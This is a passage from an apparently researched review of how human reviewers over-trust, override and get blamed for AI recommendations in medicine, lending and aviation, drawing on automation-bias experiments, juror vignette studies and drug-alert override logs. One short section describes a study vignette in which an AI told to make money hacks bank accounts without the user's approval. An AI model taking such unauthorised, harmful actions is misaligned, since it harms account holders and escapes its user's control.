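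Some AI tools seem to mislead professionals much less. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial that compared pathologists' diagnoses with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the pathologists adopted its error in a way that could have harmed the patient in only 12 of those 120 (10%). The rate may be higher among pathologists who would have been right on their own, since others would presumably have got the same cases wrong without help.

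Outside medicine, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovation proposals without AI, with an AI recommendation alone, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely than those without it to make the decision it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. They agreed with the AI more often when its rationale was persuasive and consistent. Both groups with AI did better than the group without it. However, the trade publication iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that the AI led evaluators to reject promising proposals that an expert panel had favoured.

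Deployers often add explanations to help reviewers catch errors, but in these experiments a plausible explanation or citation sometimes made an error harder to catch. An explanation on the screen therefore doesn't prove that the reviewer had a fair chance of noticing the error, so the investigator needs to read what the reviewer read.

### Measuring the sense of agency

Automation can also change how people experience their own decisions. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) distinguishes the immediate feeling of causing something from the considered judgement about whether one caused it. Researchers measure the judgement by asking people to rate it.

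To measure the sense of agency, many researchers use an effect called intentional binding. When people deliberately press a button and a tone follows a moment later, they tend to judge the interval as shorter than it was, whereas after an involuntary movement they tend to judge it as longer. Researchers therefore treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. One advantage of this method is that people can't easily adjust their answers to look good, as they might if asked whether they felt in control.

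*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used both measures in a flight simulator. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory supervised an aircraft and had to change its heading whenever another aircraft appeared on its path. At the lowest of four levels of automation, they chose the new heading, set it with a wheel and pressed a button to engage it. At the second level, the autopilot chose the heading. At the third, it also set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button. At the highest level, the participant just watched. A message 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds later showed whether the manoeuvre had worked.

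Participants estimated the delay after each manoeuvre. After each block of nine, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvres. As the autopilot took over more of the work, their estimates grew longer and their ratings fell. Pressing a button to engage a heading the autopilot has chosen and set is much like clicking "accept" on a finished recommendation. The weaker sense of agency seems to have come from having less to do with the decision beforehand. It can't have come from the button press, because participants pressed the same button when they had chosen the heading themselves.

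The experiment was small, and at the shortest delay the level of automation did not significantly affect the time estimates. Berberian and colleagues also left open whether people who feel more in control perform better. That is a serious gap for an investigator, because the harm comes from what the reviewer did.

More recent work casts doubt on the time estimates themselves. In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) had 46 students use a motorised arm to move a cursor to one of two virtual buttons. The students worked alone, with another student, or with a computer that chose a button and pulled the student's hand towards it. A tone sounded 0.3 to 0.7 seconds after each press, and the students estimated the delay.

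Afterwards, the students rated their sense of agency on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was 2.6 when they worked alone and −2.2 when they worked with the computer, where they reported that they had hardly pressed the button themselves. Their average time estimates did not differ significantly between the two conditions, although the estimates should have been clearly longer with the computer if intentional binding measured agency.

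Woolford and Suzuki think binding mainly reflects how well people can predict when an action will have its effect. The computer's pull was smooth and regular, so the students could tell when the press was coming even though they weren't in charge of it. They cite an earlier experiment in which people judged the interval as shorter after merely watching a virtual copy of their own arm press a button. The measure still has some value, because when two students worked together, those who felt they had pressed the button intentionally also gave shorter estimates. Students working with the computer may also have chosen to follow its lead, and so acted intentionally.

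The method is of little use in investigating a real decision. Limerick and colleagues note that it suits actions whose effects follow within about a second, but a caseworker may spend ten minutes on a file, and the claimant may learn the result a week later. No laboratory measure could later recover what the caseworker felt when making the decision. The investigator has only the caseworker's own account, which may have changed after the caseworker learned about the harm.

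### The drone experiment

Faas and colleagues relied on self-report but asked people directly about responsibility. Participants in their drone experiment watched videos of the drone in flight. When it ran into trouble, such as bad weather, a sound alerted them. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared, with any the AI had marked as unsafe greyed out. Depending on the group, the AI left participants with six, four, two or one of these actions. They had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

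In the first nine emergencies, the remaining actions always included the correct one. The tenth ended in a crash whatever participants chose, and they then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

Only participants left with one action felt less responsible, so the number of options mattered much less than whether they had any real choice. They could still refuse that action, but refusing couldn't save the drone, and across all groups people rejected every action offered in fewer than 2% of decisions.

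All four groups gave the developer similar responsibility ratings, even though some groups felt less responsible themselves than others. The groups with one and six options rated the AI system's responsibility differently, although the paper's abstract reports no such difference. Participants did not rate the organisation that employed the overseer, so the experiment can't show whether they would have blamed a deployer.

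Participants with one action made better and faster decisions than everyone else, while those with two or four did no better than those with six. The only restriction that improved safety was therefore the one that left participants no choice. A deployer might reasonably accept this to reduce crashes, but should then stop presenting the overseer as the person in control.

The participants were beginners and no real drone was at risk. A licensed radiologist reading a real patient's scan might feel responsible even with only one option on the screen.

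### Does a predictable bias excuse the reviewer?

The argument for excusing the reviewer is that if most people in the same position would have made the same error, it is arbitrary to blame the one who happened to make it. On this view, the organisation that designed the work should bear the blame instead, because it could have foreseen the error.

Jovchevski and colleagues reject a general excuse for reviewers, arguing that one who doesn't look at readily available evidence is plausibly negligent when the stakes are high. A reviewer who looks at the evidence and follows the system anyway fails in a different way, by handing over a judgment that was theirs to make. In their example, a loan officer thinks, with low confidence, that an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy. The AI rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the system's data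 underrepresent people with irregular work, but defers to it because it has usually been right. Knowing about this gap gave the officer a reason to trust the system less in this case, despite its good general record.

But they don't attribute every wrong acceptance to bias. If the workload was unreasonable, or the contrary evidence was too hard to reach in practice, the reviewer lacked control, and that is a better excuse than any psychological tendency. Institutional pressure can also make reviewers defer to a system without trusting it. Jovchevski and colleagues mention doctors who risk their reputations, and possibly their licences, if they prescribe more than the NarxCare system recommends. A doctor who gives in to that pressure may have judged the patient correctly.

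However, their standard for what evidence a reviewer could have used seems too strict. They count information as accessible if someone with the right expertise could recognise the contradiction "with optimal cognitive effort". Nobody keeps up optimal effort through a whole shift. A fairer test is whether a competent colleague, making the effort one can expect at that point in the day, would probably have noticed the error.

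The experiments help show what to expect of such a colleague. All but one of Skitka's students followed at least one wrong instruction, so a single commission error is poor evidence of unusual carelessness. In the CORA experiment, most physicians gave up the right answer when a citation seemed to support the wrong one, but hardly any did when no citation seemed to support it. A physician misled by a convincing citation therefore has a much stronger excuse than one who accepted an answer that the sources plainly didn't support. These rates come from laboratories, so any results from the reviewer's own workplace would be better evidence.

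Because deployers can predict automation bias, they can be expected to do something about it. Many respond by instructing reviewers to check every recommendation. Skitka tested this on another 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not significantly reduce commission errors, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction or giving the student a partner who also watched the screen. Training that explained automation bias and how to avoid it cut commission errors from an average of 3.8 out of six to 2.6, but had no effect on omission errors.

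The participants were students doing a simulated flying task for course credit, so the result may not apply fully to loan officers. It should still make an investigator sceptical of a deployer whose only safeguard is an instruction in the manual. A bank that has read this research, or has seen its own staff accept planted errors, knows that many employees will miss wrong recommendations. If it only reminds them to be careful, it has accepted that risk on behalf of its customers.

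The reviewer's fault does not necessarily shrink as the deployer's grows. Suppose the bank in the loan example knew about the gap in the data and kept using the system unchanged. The bank is at fault for that, and the officer, who also knew about the gap, is still at fault for ignoring it. If the bank had kept the gap to itself, the officer would have had far less reason to doubt the score, and most of the fault would lie with the bank. The officer is equally prone to automation bias in both cases, so the difference in fault comes from the information the bank withheld.

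Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a system can be rational when it is reliably and significantly better than people at a task they can't verify. A reviewer who overrides such a system may do more harm than one who follows it. But then the reviewer isn't much of a safeguard, and the people who judged the system good enough to follow have to answer for its errors.

### Does feeling less responsible make a reviewer less responsible?

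In the last emergency of the drone experiment, every action led to a crash. Participants with six options were no more able to prevent it than participants with one, yet they felt more responsible. Their sense of responsibility depended on how much choice they seemed to have.

Having only one option reduces a person's responsibility and gives them good reason to feel less responsible, but the feeling itself doesn't reduce their responsibility. A conscientious person might still feel fully responsible, but they would be no more to blame. Likewise, a reviewer with full access to the file, plenty of time and a working override button is no less responsible because they feel like a cog in a machine.

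Feeling that a decision belongs to the machine may itself contribute to errors. In Skitka's first experiment, students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. They answered the question after the flights, so some may have agreed as a way of explaining their errors to themselves. But if the feeling does make people check less carefully, treating it as an excuse would favour the least careful reviewers.

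A deployer can make reviewers feel that decisions are not theirs, and it then bears some responsibility. It might tell staff that the system makes the decisions, reverse their overrides without explanation, or design a screen on which "accept" is the only button that works properly. When a reviewer says "it never felt like my decision", an investigator should check for such practices. If the reviewer did have a real choice, the statement describes their state of mind but does not change their duty.

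Investigators should be equally careful with reviewers who blame themselves. A radiologist who missed a fracture may say "I should have caught it" out of guilt, because their name is on the report. If the fracture was invisible at the resolution of the hospital's screens, the radiologist could not have caught it, and an investigator who accepts the self-blame without checking further will leave the same screens in use.

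## How jurors and the public assign blame

Jurors, managers, regulators and newspaper readers usually decide whether a reviewer deserves blame, and most of them learn about the decision only after the harm. Few malpractice cases involving AI have reached a jury, so researchers write short invented cases called vignettes, change one detail at a time, and ask people to judge the person who made the decision.

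### A doctor, a dose and a lawsuit

Malpractice law tends to protect doctors who give standard treatment, so legal scholars predicted that doctors would run a greater legal risk if they followed unusual advice from an AI system. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this prediction in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

In March 2020, about 2,000 American adults each read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital routinely used a system called Oncology-AI, which recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large. Her doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Tobia and colleagues analysed the answers of the 1,356 people who passed their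 checks.

For *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults in 2023, and with 248 German physicians in 2023 and 2024. German courts appoint independent medical experts whose opinions often decide a malpractice case, so physicians there have some of the influence that jurors have in the United States. The table gives the average ratings.

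| What the doctor did | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German physicians | German public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Accepted advice to give the nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Rejected advice to give the nonstandard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

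Tacconelli and colleagues give the German physicians' figure as 60.07, a misprint for 6.07, since the scale stops at 7 and their other statistics fit 6.07.

In 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had recommended the larger dose. For doctors who gave the larger dose, the scores were 5.09 if the AI had recommended it and 3.87 if it had not. Going against the AI therefore lowered the score by 1.22 points with either dose, while departing from standard care lowered it by 0.68. A doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose did both, and so scored lowest.

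Tobia and colleagues conclude that people consider both the AI's advice and standard care. The ratings didn't split into two clusters when the two conflicted, which they should have done if the averages had come from a mixture of people who cared only about the AI's advice and people who cared only about standard care. In a follow-up question, 77% of participants rated both considerations at or above the midpoint of the importance scale.

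The American results were in the same order in 2023, but the differences were much smaller. Going against the AI lowered the rating by 0.42 points, and departing from standard care lowered it by 0.29. The two experiments used different recruitment companies and slightly different wording for the question, so comparing them may overstate how much attitudes changed.

By 2023, Americans' ratings of accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice also did not differ significantly. Tacconelli and colleagues call the two "statistically equivalent", but they counted differences of up to half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points, as equivalent. That is more than the 0.71-point difference between accepting and rejecting standard advice, which they treat as important. Their estimate of the actual difference is more informative, at 0.13 points and probably no more than about 0.4.

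The German physicians were more lenient than either public, and rated a doctor who accepted nonstandard advice as highly as one who accepted standard advice. Tacconelli and colleagues think the physicians, too, considered both the AI's advice and standard care. However, the effect of standard care was not statistically significant in this small group, so the physicians may have cared mainly about the AI's advice. They all came from university hospitals and may have had less courtroom experience than court-appointed experts.

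All but one of the average ratings were above the midpoint of 4, so even doctors who departed from both the AI's advice and standard care usually seemed more reasonable than not. A low rating therefore isn't the same as a verdict against the doctor.

### When the AI saw what the radiologist missed

In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked participants for something closer to a verdict. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, more than 1,300 people read about two radiologists being sued, one for missing bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and the other for missing an abnormality in a patient's chest. Some participants read nothing about AI, while others read that an AI system had either caught the problem or missed it too. Some of those who read about AI also learned how often it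 made errors.

In every version of the brain case, the radiologist missed the same bleed. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had caught it. If the groups were about equal in size, each had around 260 people, so the gap between 50% and 56% could easily be chance, but the jump to 75% could not.

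Telling participants how often the AI was wrong helped the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, some participants were told its false omission rate, the share of scans the AI clears that do contain an abnormality. A third of them sided with the patient, compared with half of those who weren't told. Bernstein suggests that people often think of AI as "magic" and have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes.

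This is also a reason for an investigator to ask for the system's error rates before judging an override. Suppose an AI system flags 100 scans and 95 turn out to be normal. A radiologist who dismisses one of the five real problems has made a much more understandable mistake than if 95 of the flags had been right.

The same team then varied how the radiologist worked with the AI in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026). The 282 participants read that an AI system had correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result already available. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards.

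After the single read, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) decided that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after the double read. The second figure is close to the 56% in the earlier version of this case without AI. Comparing separate experiments is risky, but the first read seems to have removed most of the extra blame for contradicting the AI.

The experiment can't show why. A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the AI's answer makes an independent first judgment but also looks at the scan twice, and participants may have rewarded the extra effort. It is also unknown whether a double read would reduce liability when the AI misses the problem too, according to the medical news site AJMC (2026). The second look didn't help this patient, and an investigator could reasonably think it worse to miss a bleed twice, the second time with a warning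 on the screen, than to miss it once.

These results are consistent with those on chemotherapy doses. In both sets of experiments, people judged doctors most harshly for rejecting the AI's advice when they had another reason to think it was good, which was standard practice in the dose experiments and learning later that the AI had been right in the radiology experiments. A doctor who rejects unusual advice can say that most colleagues would have done the same, but a radiologist who dismissed a correct warning has no such defence unless someone brings up the system's false alarms.

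### Stories that always end in harm

All of these medical vignettes end with an injured patient, because a malpractice case requires an injury. The injury makes the advice look wrong if the doctor accepted it and right if the doctor rejected it, and Tobia and colleagues interpret their own vignettes this way. It is therefore hard to tell whether participants dislike overrides in general or only overrides of good advice.

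To separate the two, researchers would need a story in which a doctor rejects bad advice and then makes a different mistake. They would also need stories in which an override saves the patient, to see whether people give the doctor credit.

The vignettes also can't show a doctor's overall legal risk, which depends on how likely the patient is to be harmed and how a jury would react to the harm. Tobia and colleagues give the example of a doctor who is extremely confident that a standard recommendation will hurt a particular patient. A jury might be kinder to the doctor for accepting it, but if rejecting it prevents the injury, there will probably be no lawsuit.

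Unlike participants who read a page of text, jurors in a real trial would also hear experts from both sides, listen to lawyers argue over whether the AI's warning was clear, and discuss the case with each other. Most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them, although lawyers negotiate settlements with the likely verdict in mind. The percentages from these experiments are best used to compare versions of a story, and they are poor predictions of how often real radiologists would lose.

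### Following advice and sharing the work

One experiment gives some idea of how people react to ignored advice itself, because it involved no injuries or mistakes. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), 60 people chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 points while 40 went to a charity. Some first read advice, written by GPT-4 or by another person, that recommended one of the options. Then 633 American evaluators learned what advice the decision-makers had received and what they had chosen. Evaluators could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point spent took three from the decision-maker.

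Participants spent an average of 5.41 points punishing people who made the selfish choice without advice. They spent 4.34 on those who had followed selfish advice and 6.12 on those who had ignored advice to be generous. These amounts did not differ significantly depending on whether the advice came from the AI or a person.

Evaluators spent slightly more on punishing people who gave to charity against selfish advice (about 2.2 points) than people who gave without advice (1.9). The gap is tiny, but it suggests that some people dislike seeing advice disregarded, even when it was bad. However, these decision-makers knew what they were choosing, while a reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation has usually made an honest mistake.

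*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) also found that advice can reduce blame. Participants considered apparently racially biased decisions in courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare. They held the decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had contributed to the decision, and a human adviser had about the same effect.

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with 1,801 participants in total, about a bank employee who processed loan applications with either an AI system or a colleague. The bank later found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. Participants never learned which of the two had caused the mistake, and divided the responsibility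 between them on a scale from 0 to 100.

In all four studies, participants gave the employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI system than when it was a human. For a simple filing error, for example, the employee's share was 65 with an AI partner and 54 with a human one. The difference also appeared when participants imagined being the employee, although people usually prefer to blame someone else.

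Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see AI systems as having little autonomy at work. This explanation accounted for a little under half of the effect in the study that tested it. The researchers didn't register their plans in advance, which leaves more room for chance findings, but the result recurred in four separate samples.

The scenario in the experiments resembles an investigation in which the records don't show who made the mistake. The results suggest that people then assign the loan officer more of the responsibility than they would assign to one of two human colleagues.

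### The override button

A reviewer can also be blamed just for having an override available. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) reports that observers hold people more responsible if they could in theory have taken control, even when they lacked the time or ability.

*The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024) describes an experiment in which 136 Norwegians read about a fully autonomous car that swerved and injured two drivers. Half learned that the car also had a manual mode, which the owner had chosen not to use. Those participants condemned the owner more than the others did and held the manufacturer less liable, though they still thought the manufacturer more liable than the owner. The researchers found the same pattern with a surgical robot, an AI system that misread an X-ray and a stock-picking program.

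This is experimental evidence for Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. A hospital that adds an override button to a system its staff can't realistically check may reduce the blame on itself and the developer without making any patient safer. Observers also seem to judge differently from the people doing the work. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants felt less responsible when their only alternative to the AI's choice was useless.

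*In the loop, out of sync* tested whether it matters how closely a person supervises an AI system. In its scenario, a hospital's AI system wrongly gave a patient low priority, and the patient died. In the first experiment, 260 people read that a nurse had to authorise each of the system's decisions, could step in when necessary, or had no part in them. Participants rated the nurse's responsibility about the same in the first two versions, and very differently only when the nurse had no part. The public seems to care little about the distinction between approving every decision and being able to intervene, though lawyers and regulators often emphasise it.

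A second experiment, with 520 people, varied how well the hospital had kept the system under human control. In the version with better control, the system responded to the considerations that staff thought important, and its behaviour could be traced to someone who understood its abilities and limits. When the system did not meet these conditions, participants blamed the hospital's IT staff and board more, but their blame of the nurse did not change.

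A nurse's lawyer who proves that the hospital couldn't trace the system's behaviour may increase the blame on the board without reducing the blame on the nurse. Traceability had a fairly small effect on blame for the IT staff and the board, explaining about 2% and 3% of the variation in their ratings.

### Blaming the machine

People are willing to blame an AI system that acts by itself. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking into bank accounts. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78.4 and the user's at 45. However, the user had never approved the hacking. A reviewer who clicks "accept" has seen what the system proposes, which probably makes the result much harder to attribute to the machine.

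A court can't assign legal fault to an AI system, so any blame people would like to give it has to go elsewhere. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to each act as a juror in two of four cases. In one case, scammers used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user of the AI, its deployer and the AI. Then they learned that an AI system is not a legal person, and divided the fault again among the other three.

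In the first round, 36% of participants assigned some of the fault to the AI. Much of this later moved to the deployer, but in 27% to 73% of the affected answers, depending on how the researchers counted, some moved to the victim or the user. That range is too wide to give a reliable rate. The users had also prompted a generative AI system, which is a different role from reviewing recommendations at work.

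Still, the experiment shows a danger in investigation reports that assign part of the fault to "the system". Someone will later have to reassign that part, and may give it to the patient or the reviewer without recording why. Investigators can avoid this by naming the people or organisation behind each failure, such as the developer who left out a warning or the manager who ignored one.

### Why the results conflict

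Much of the apparent conflict disappears once it is clear what each experiment compared.

| Experiment | What the person did | Compared with | Effect on blame for the person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bernstein's first experiment, described by Brown University | Contradicted an AI that was right | Same error without AI | Higher |
| Leib and colleagues | Followed selfish advice | Same choice without advice | Lower |
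| Leib and colleagues | Followed an AI's selfish advice | Followed a person's selfish advice | Same punishment |
| *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* | Made a biased decision with AI input | Same decision without AI input | Lower |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Shared an error with an AI | Shared an error with a colleague | Higher |
| Arnestad and colleagues | Relied on an AI that had a manual mode | Relied on an AI without one | Higher |

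Following advice tends to reduce blame compared with having no advice. This is compatible with Nyilasy's finding that people assign less responsibility to an AI partner than to a human one, because advice from an AI system can reduce a reviewer's blame, but by less than advice from a human colleague would.

How much blame people assign also depends on how researchers ask the question. Nyilasy and colleagues made participants divide responsibility between a person and a machine, and so did Avery in the bail experiment that showed "fumble bias". Anyone who doubts that a machine can deserve blame then has to give more to the person. Leib and colleagues asked the same evaluators both to divide responsibility for a selfish choice that followed advice and to decide how much to punish the decision-maker. The evaluators gave an AI adviser slightly less responsibility than a human one (35.7 compared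 with 37.8 out of 100), but the source of the advice made no difference to the punishment. A manager who asks "how much of this was the loan officer's fault and how much the system's?" may therefore get a harsher answer about the officer than one who asks what should happen to the officer.

Some conflicts between studies have no such explanation. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, by Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, reports two experiments about judges who used an algorithm's advice. The researchers expected the advice to change how much people blamed the judge, but found no support for this, whether the judge agreed or disagreed with the algorithm. They registered their plans in advance and used three representative American samples, so this is stronger evidence about judges than Avery's experiment with 130 people. Perhaps the public holds judges fully responsible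 whatever advice they receive, because deciding is so clearly their job. If so, the effects found with radiologists may not apply to every profession.

### What a recorded disagreement costs

Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have a reason to go along with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Patients then face extra scans and anxiety, and everyone else faces higher healthcare costs.

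The disagreement puts the radiologist at legal risk because someone can prove it. If the hospital stores the AI's warning next to the radiologist's report, a patient's lawyer can show the jury both. Overrides that turn out well bring no comparable benefit, because people rarely notice them.

This can discourage even a good override. Suppose a reviewer expects 10 out of 1,000 patients to be harmed if the reviewer accepts a certain kind of recommendation, and 8 if the reviewer overrides it. Suppose every injured patient sues, and the reviewer loses half the cases after accepting and three-quarters after overriding, roughly as in the brain-bleed experiment. The reviewer would then lose five cases after accepting and six after overriding, even though overriding spares two patients. With these odds, overriding reduces the reviewer's legal risk only if it prevents more than a third of the injuries.

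The real odds will differ, because those figures come from one invented case and the experiments measured how mock jurors reacted, not how radiologists behave. The pressure to agree can sometimes help patients. If a system's warnings about brain bleeds are usually right, a radiologist who orders another scan out of fear of a lawsuit may save a life. The pressure does the most damage when the system is often wrong and the reviewer knows it, because those patients most need someone to disagree.

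A hospital would do better to keep a detailed record than to protect its radiologists by not storing the AI's output. Without that output, nobody could later tell whether a radiologist had ignored a warning or never received one. But a log with only the AI's warning and the word "override" omits details that could help the radiologist. In Bernstein's experiments, participants judged radiologists less harshly when they knew the system's error rates or learned that the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI's answer.

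## Overrides in clinical decision support

Hospitals have logged overrides for more than two decades, mostly from software much simpler than modern AI. Clinical decision support is software that gives staff advice about a particular patient while they work. The most studied kind checks a doctor's drug orders against the patient's record and a database of known dangers. It shows an alert if, for example, the new drug interacts badly with one the patient already takes. Newer kinds include AI systems that mark possible tumours on scans or move urgent scans to the front of the queue.

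Most prescribing alerts let the doctor cancel the order, change it or continue without changing it, which counts as an override. The log usually records which alert appeared, whether the doctor overrode it, and sometimes a reason the doctor picked from a list. Several research teams have compared these entries with patients' charts to find out whether the doctors had good grounds for overriding the alerts.

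### When experts checked the overrides

In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies of prescribing alerts. Override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors read the charts and judged the overrides against criteria based on guidelines and earlier research. The share they considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The table gives the lowest and highest figures from the individual studies for six types of alert.

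| What the alert warned about | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Poor kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| Patient's age | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Poly and colleagues give different summary ranges for some alert types. For kidney alerts, their range leaves out a study in which only 12% of overrides were appropriate.

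A high override rate can mean that the alerts are poor. In one intensive care study, staff overrode 97% of the kidney alerts, and reviewers approved of 88% of those overrides. The same staff overrode only 2% of the alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, but reviewers approved of just 14% of those overrides. An investigator reviewing a single override should therefore be more suspicious if it was of an older-patient alert. A manager counting bad overrides would still find more among the kidney alerts, roughly 12 per 100 alerts compared with 2.

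*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) reports that doctors at two hospitals in Riyadh overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million alerts in two and a half years. Nearly 80% of the alerts warned of a duplicate drug. A doctor who ordered tablets of different strengths to make up a nine-milligram dose of warfarin could set off several of these duplicate alerts. For inpatients, the software produced more than three alerts for every drug ordered.

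Two pharmacists judged 79% of a sample of 307 overrides appropriate. They checked similar numbers of most types, and weighting each type by how often doctors overrode it raises the figure to about 87%. Allergy alerts made up only 0.3% of the total, so neither figure is a good guide to them. The pharmacists judged 14 of the 37 drug-allergy overrides they checked inappropriate, and an allergic reaction can kill. Allergy overrides were among the safest in the studies that Poly and colleagues list, so a hospital can't assume that figures from elsewhere apply to its own staff.

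The meaning of "appropriate" also varies between studies because each research team wrote its own criteria, although reviewers within a study usually agreed closely with each other. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) counted an override of an interaction alert as inappropriate if the patient faced any risk from the interaction, however rare. By that standard, all 15 overrides of interaction alerts were inappropriate. Other studies accepted a plan to monitor the patient as a good reason to override an alert.

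Inappropriate overrides seem to harm patients. Five of the 23 studies looked for injuries from the drugs, and Poly and colleagues report that all five found an increase after inappropriate overrides.

### Reasons chosen from a list

Hospitals ask for a reason when a doctor overrides an alert, partly to make doctors think and partly to find out which alerts are useless. If a patient later sues, the reason can also be evidence that the doctor knew about the danger and accepted it for a purpose. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) examined how well lists of override reasons meet these aims at ten American healthcare organisations. Doctors there overrode 91% of 3.1 million interaction alerts in 2016. The lists ranged from three reasons to 100.

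In about 85,000 overrides, the chosen reason had nothing to do with drug interactions. One option was "Patient is NOT pregnant". Many of the organisations used the same list of reasons for every type of alert, so some doctors were probably clicking the first option.

The Riyadh logs contain even less information. The most common reason, at 43%, was "physician approved override", which only records that an override happened. In another 38%, the doctor chose no reason. Doctors typed an explanation in fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". They also chose "physician reviewed drug interaction" 329,606 times but overrode only 310,096 interaction alerts, so at least 19,000 of those entries must have been for other kinds of alerts.

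A doctor interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (Stroud, Curtis and colleagues, 2025) similarly described "alarms and warnings all the time that I just quickly click through".

A doctor may give a sensible reason for an override but never do what it describes. In the study by Wright and colleagues, about 40% of the overrides with a reason gave a promise to monitor the patient or take precautions. At nearly all the organisations, the doctor then had to order the blood test or heart tracing separately. An investigator can easily check the patient's record for that order. If there is none, the stated reason is evidence against the doctor, because it shows that they knew what was needed.

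In about 53,000 other overrides, doctors attributed the decision to someone else, giving reasons such as "defer to pharmacist". The software did not necessarily pass these reasons on to the pharmacist, so the doctor and the pharmacist could each believe the other was checking. The doctor often remained responsible for the order.

Some reason codes are more informative than others. At the hospital in the 2018 study, only 22 of the 493 staff who overrode alerts chose "inaccurate warning". Those 22 did not use it as a default, and reviewers agreed with 66% of the overrides they checked. But staff who picked a reason from the list could not add a comment, so a doctor with an unusual but excellent reason could not record it.

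Logged acceptances can also mislead an investigator who doesn't check what happened afterward. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that many doctors who had apparently accepted an alert later prescribed the same drug anyway. The researchers reclassified a case as an override if the patient received an identical prescription within 48 hours.

### When radiologists disagree with AI

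A radiologist often overrides an AI system without clicking anything, by writing a report that differs from its output. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) therefore identified disagreements by comparing 650 reports with the stored output of a tool that detects and measures lung nodules. The 18 radiologists who wrote the reports had full access to that output.

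The radiologist's report and the AI output differed in 546 scans, or 84%. In 340 of those, they differed on a nodule that could affect the patient's care. A senior chest radiologist reviewed the disagreements and agreed with the original report in all but two. The reviewer could see the original report, which may have made this more likely, and the study covered only one tool. Still, anyone who treated the AI output as correct would have wrongly suspected the radiologists of hundreds of errors.

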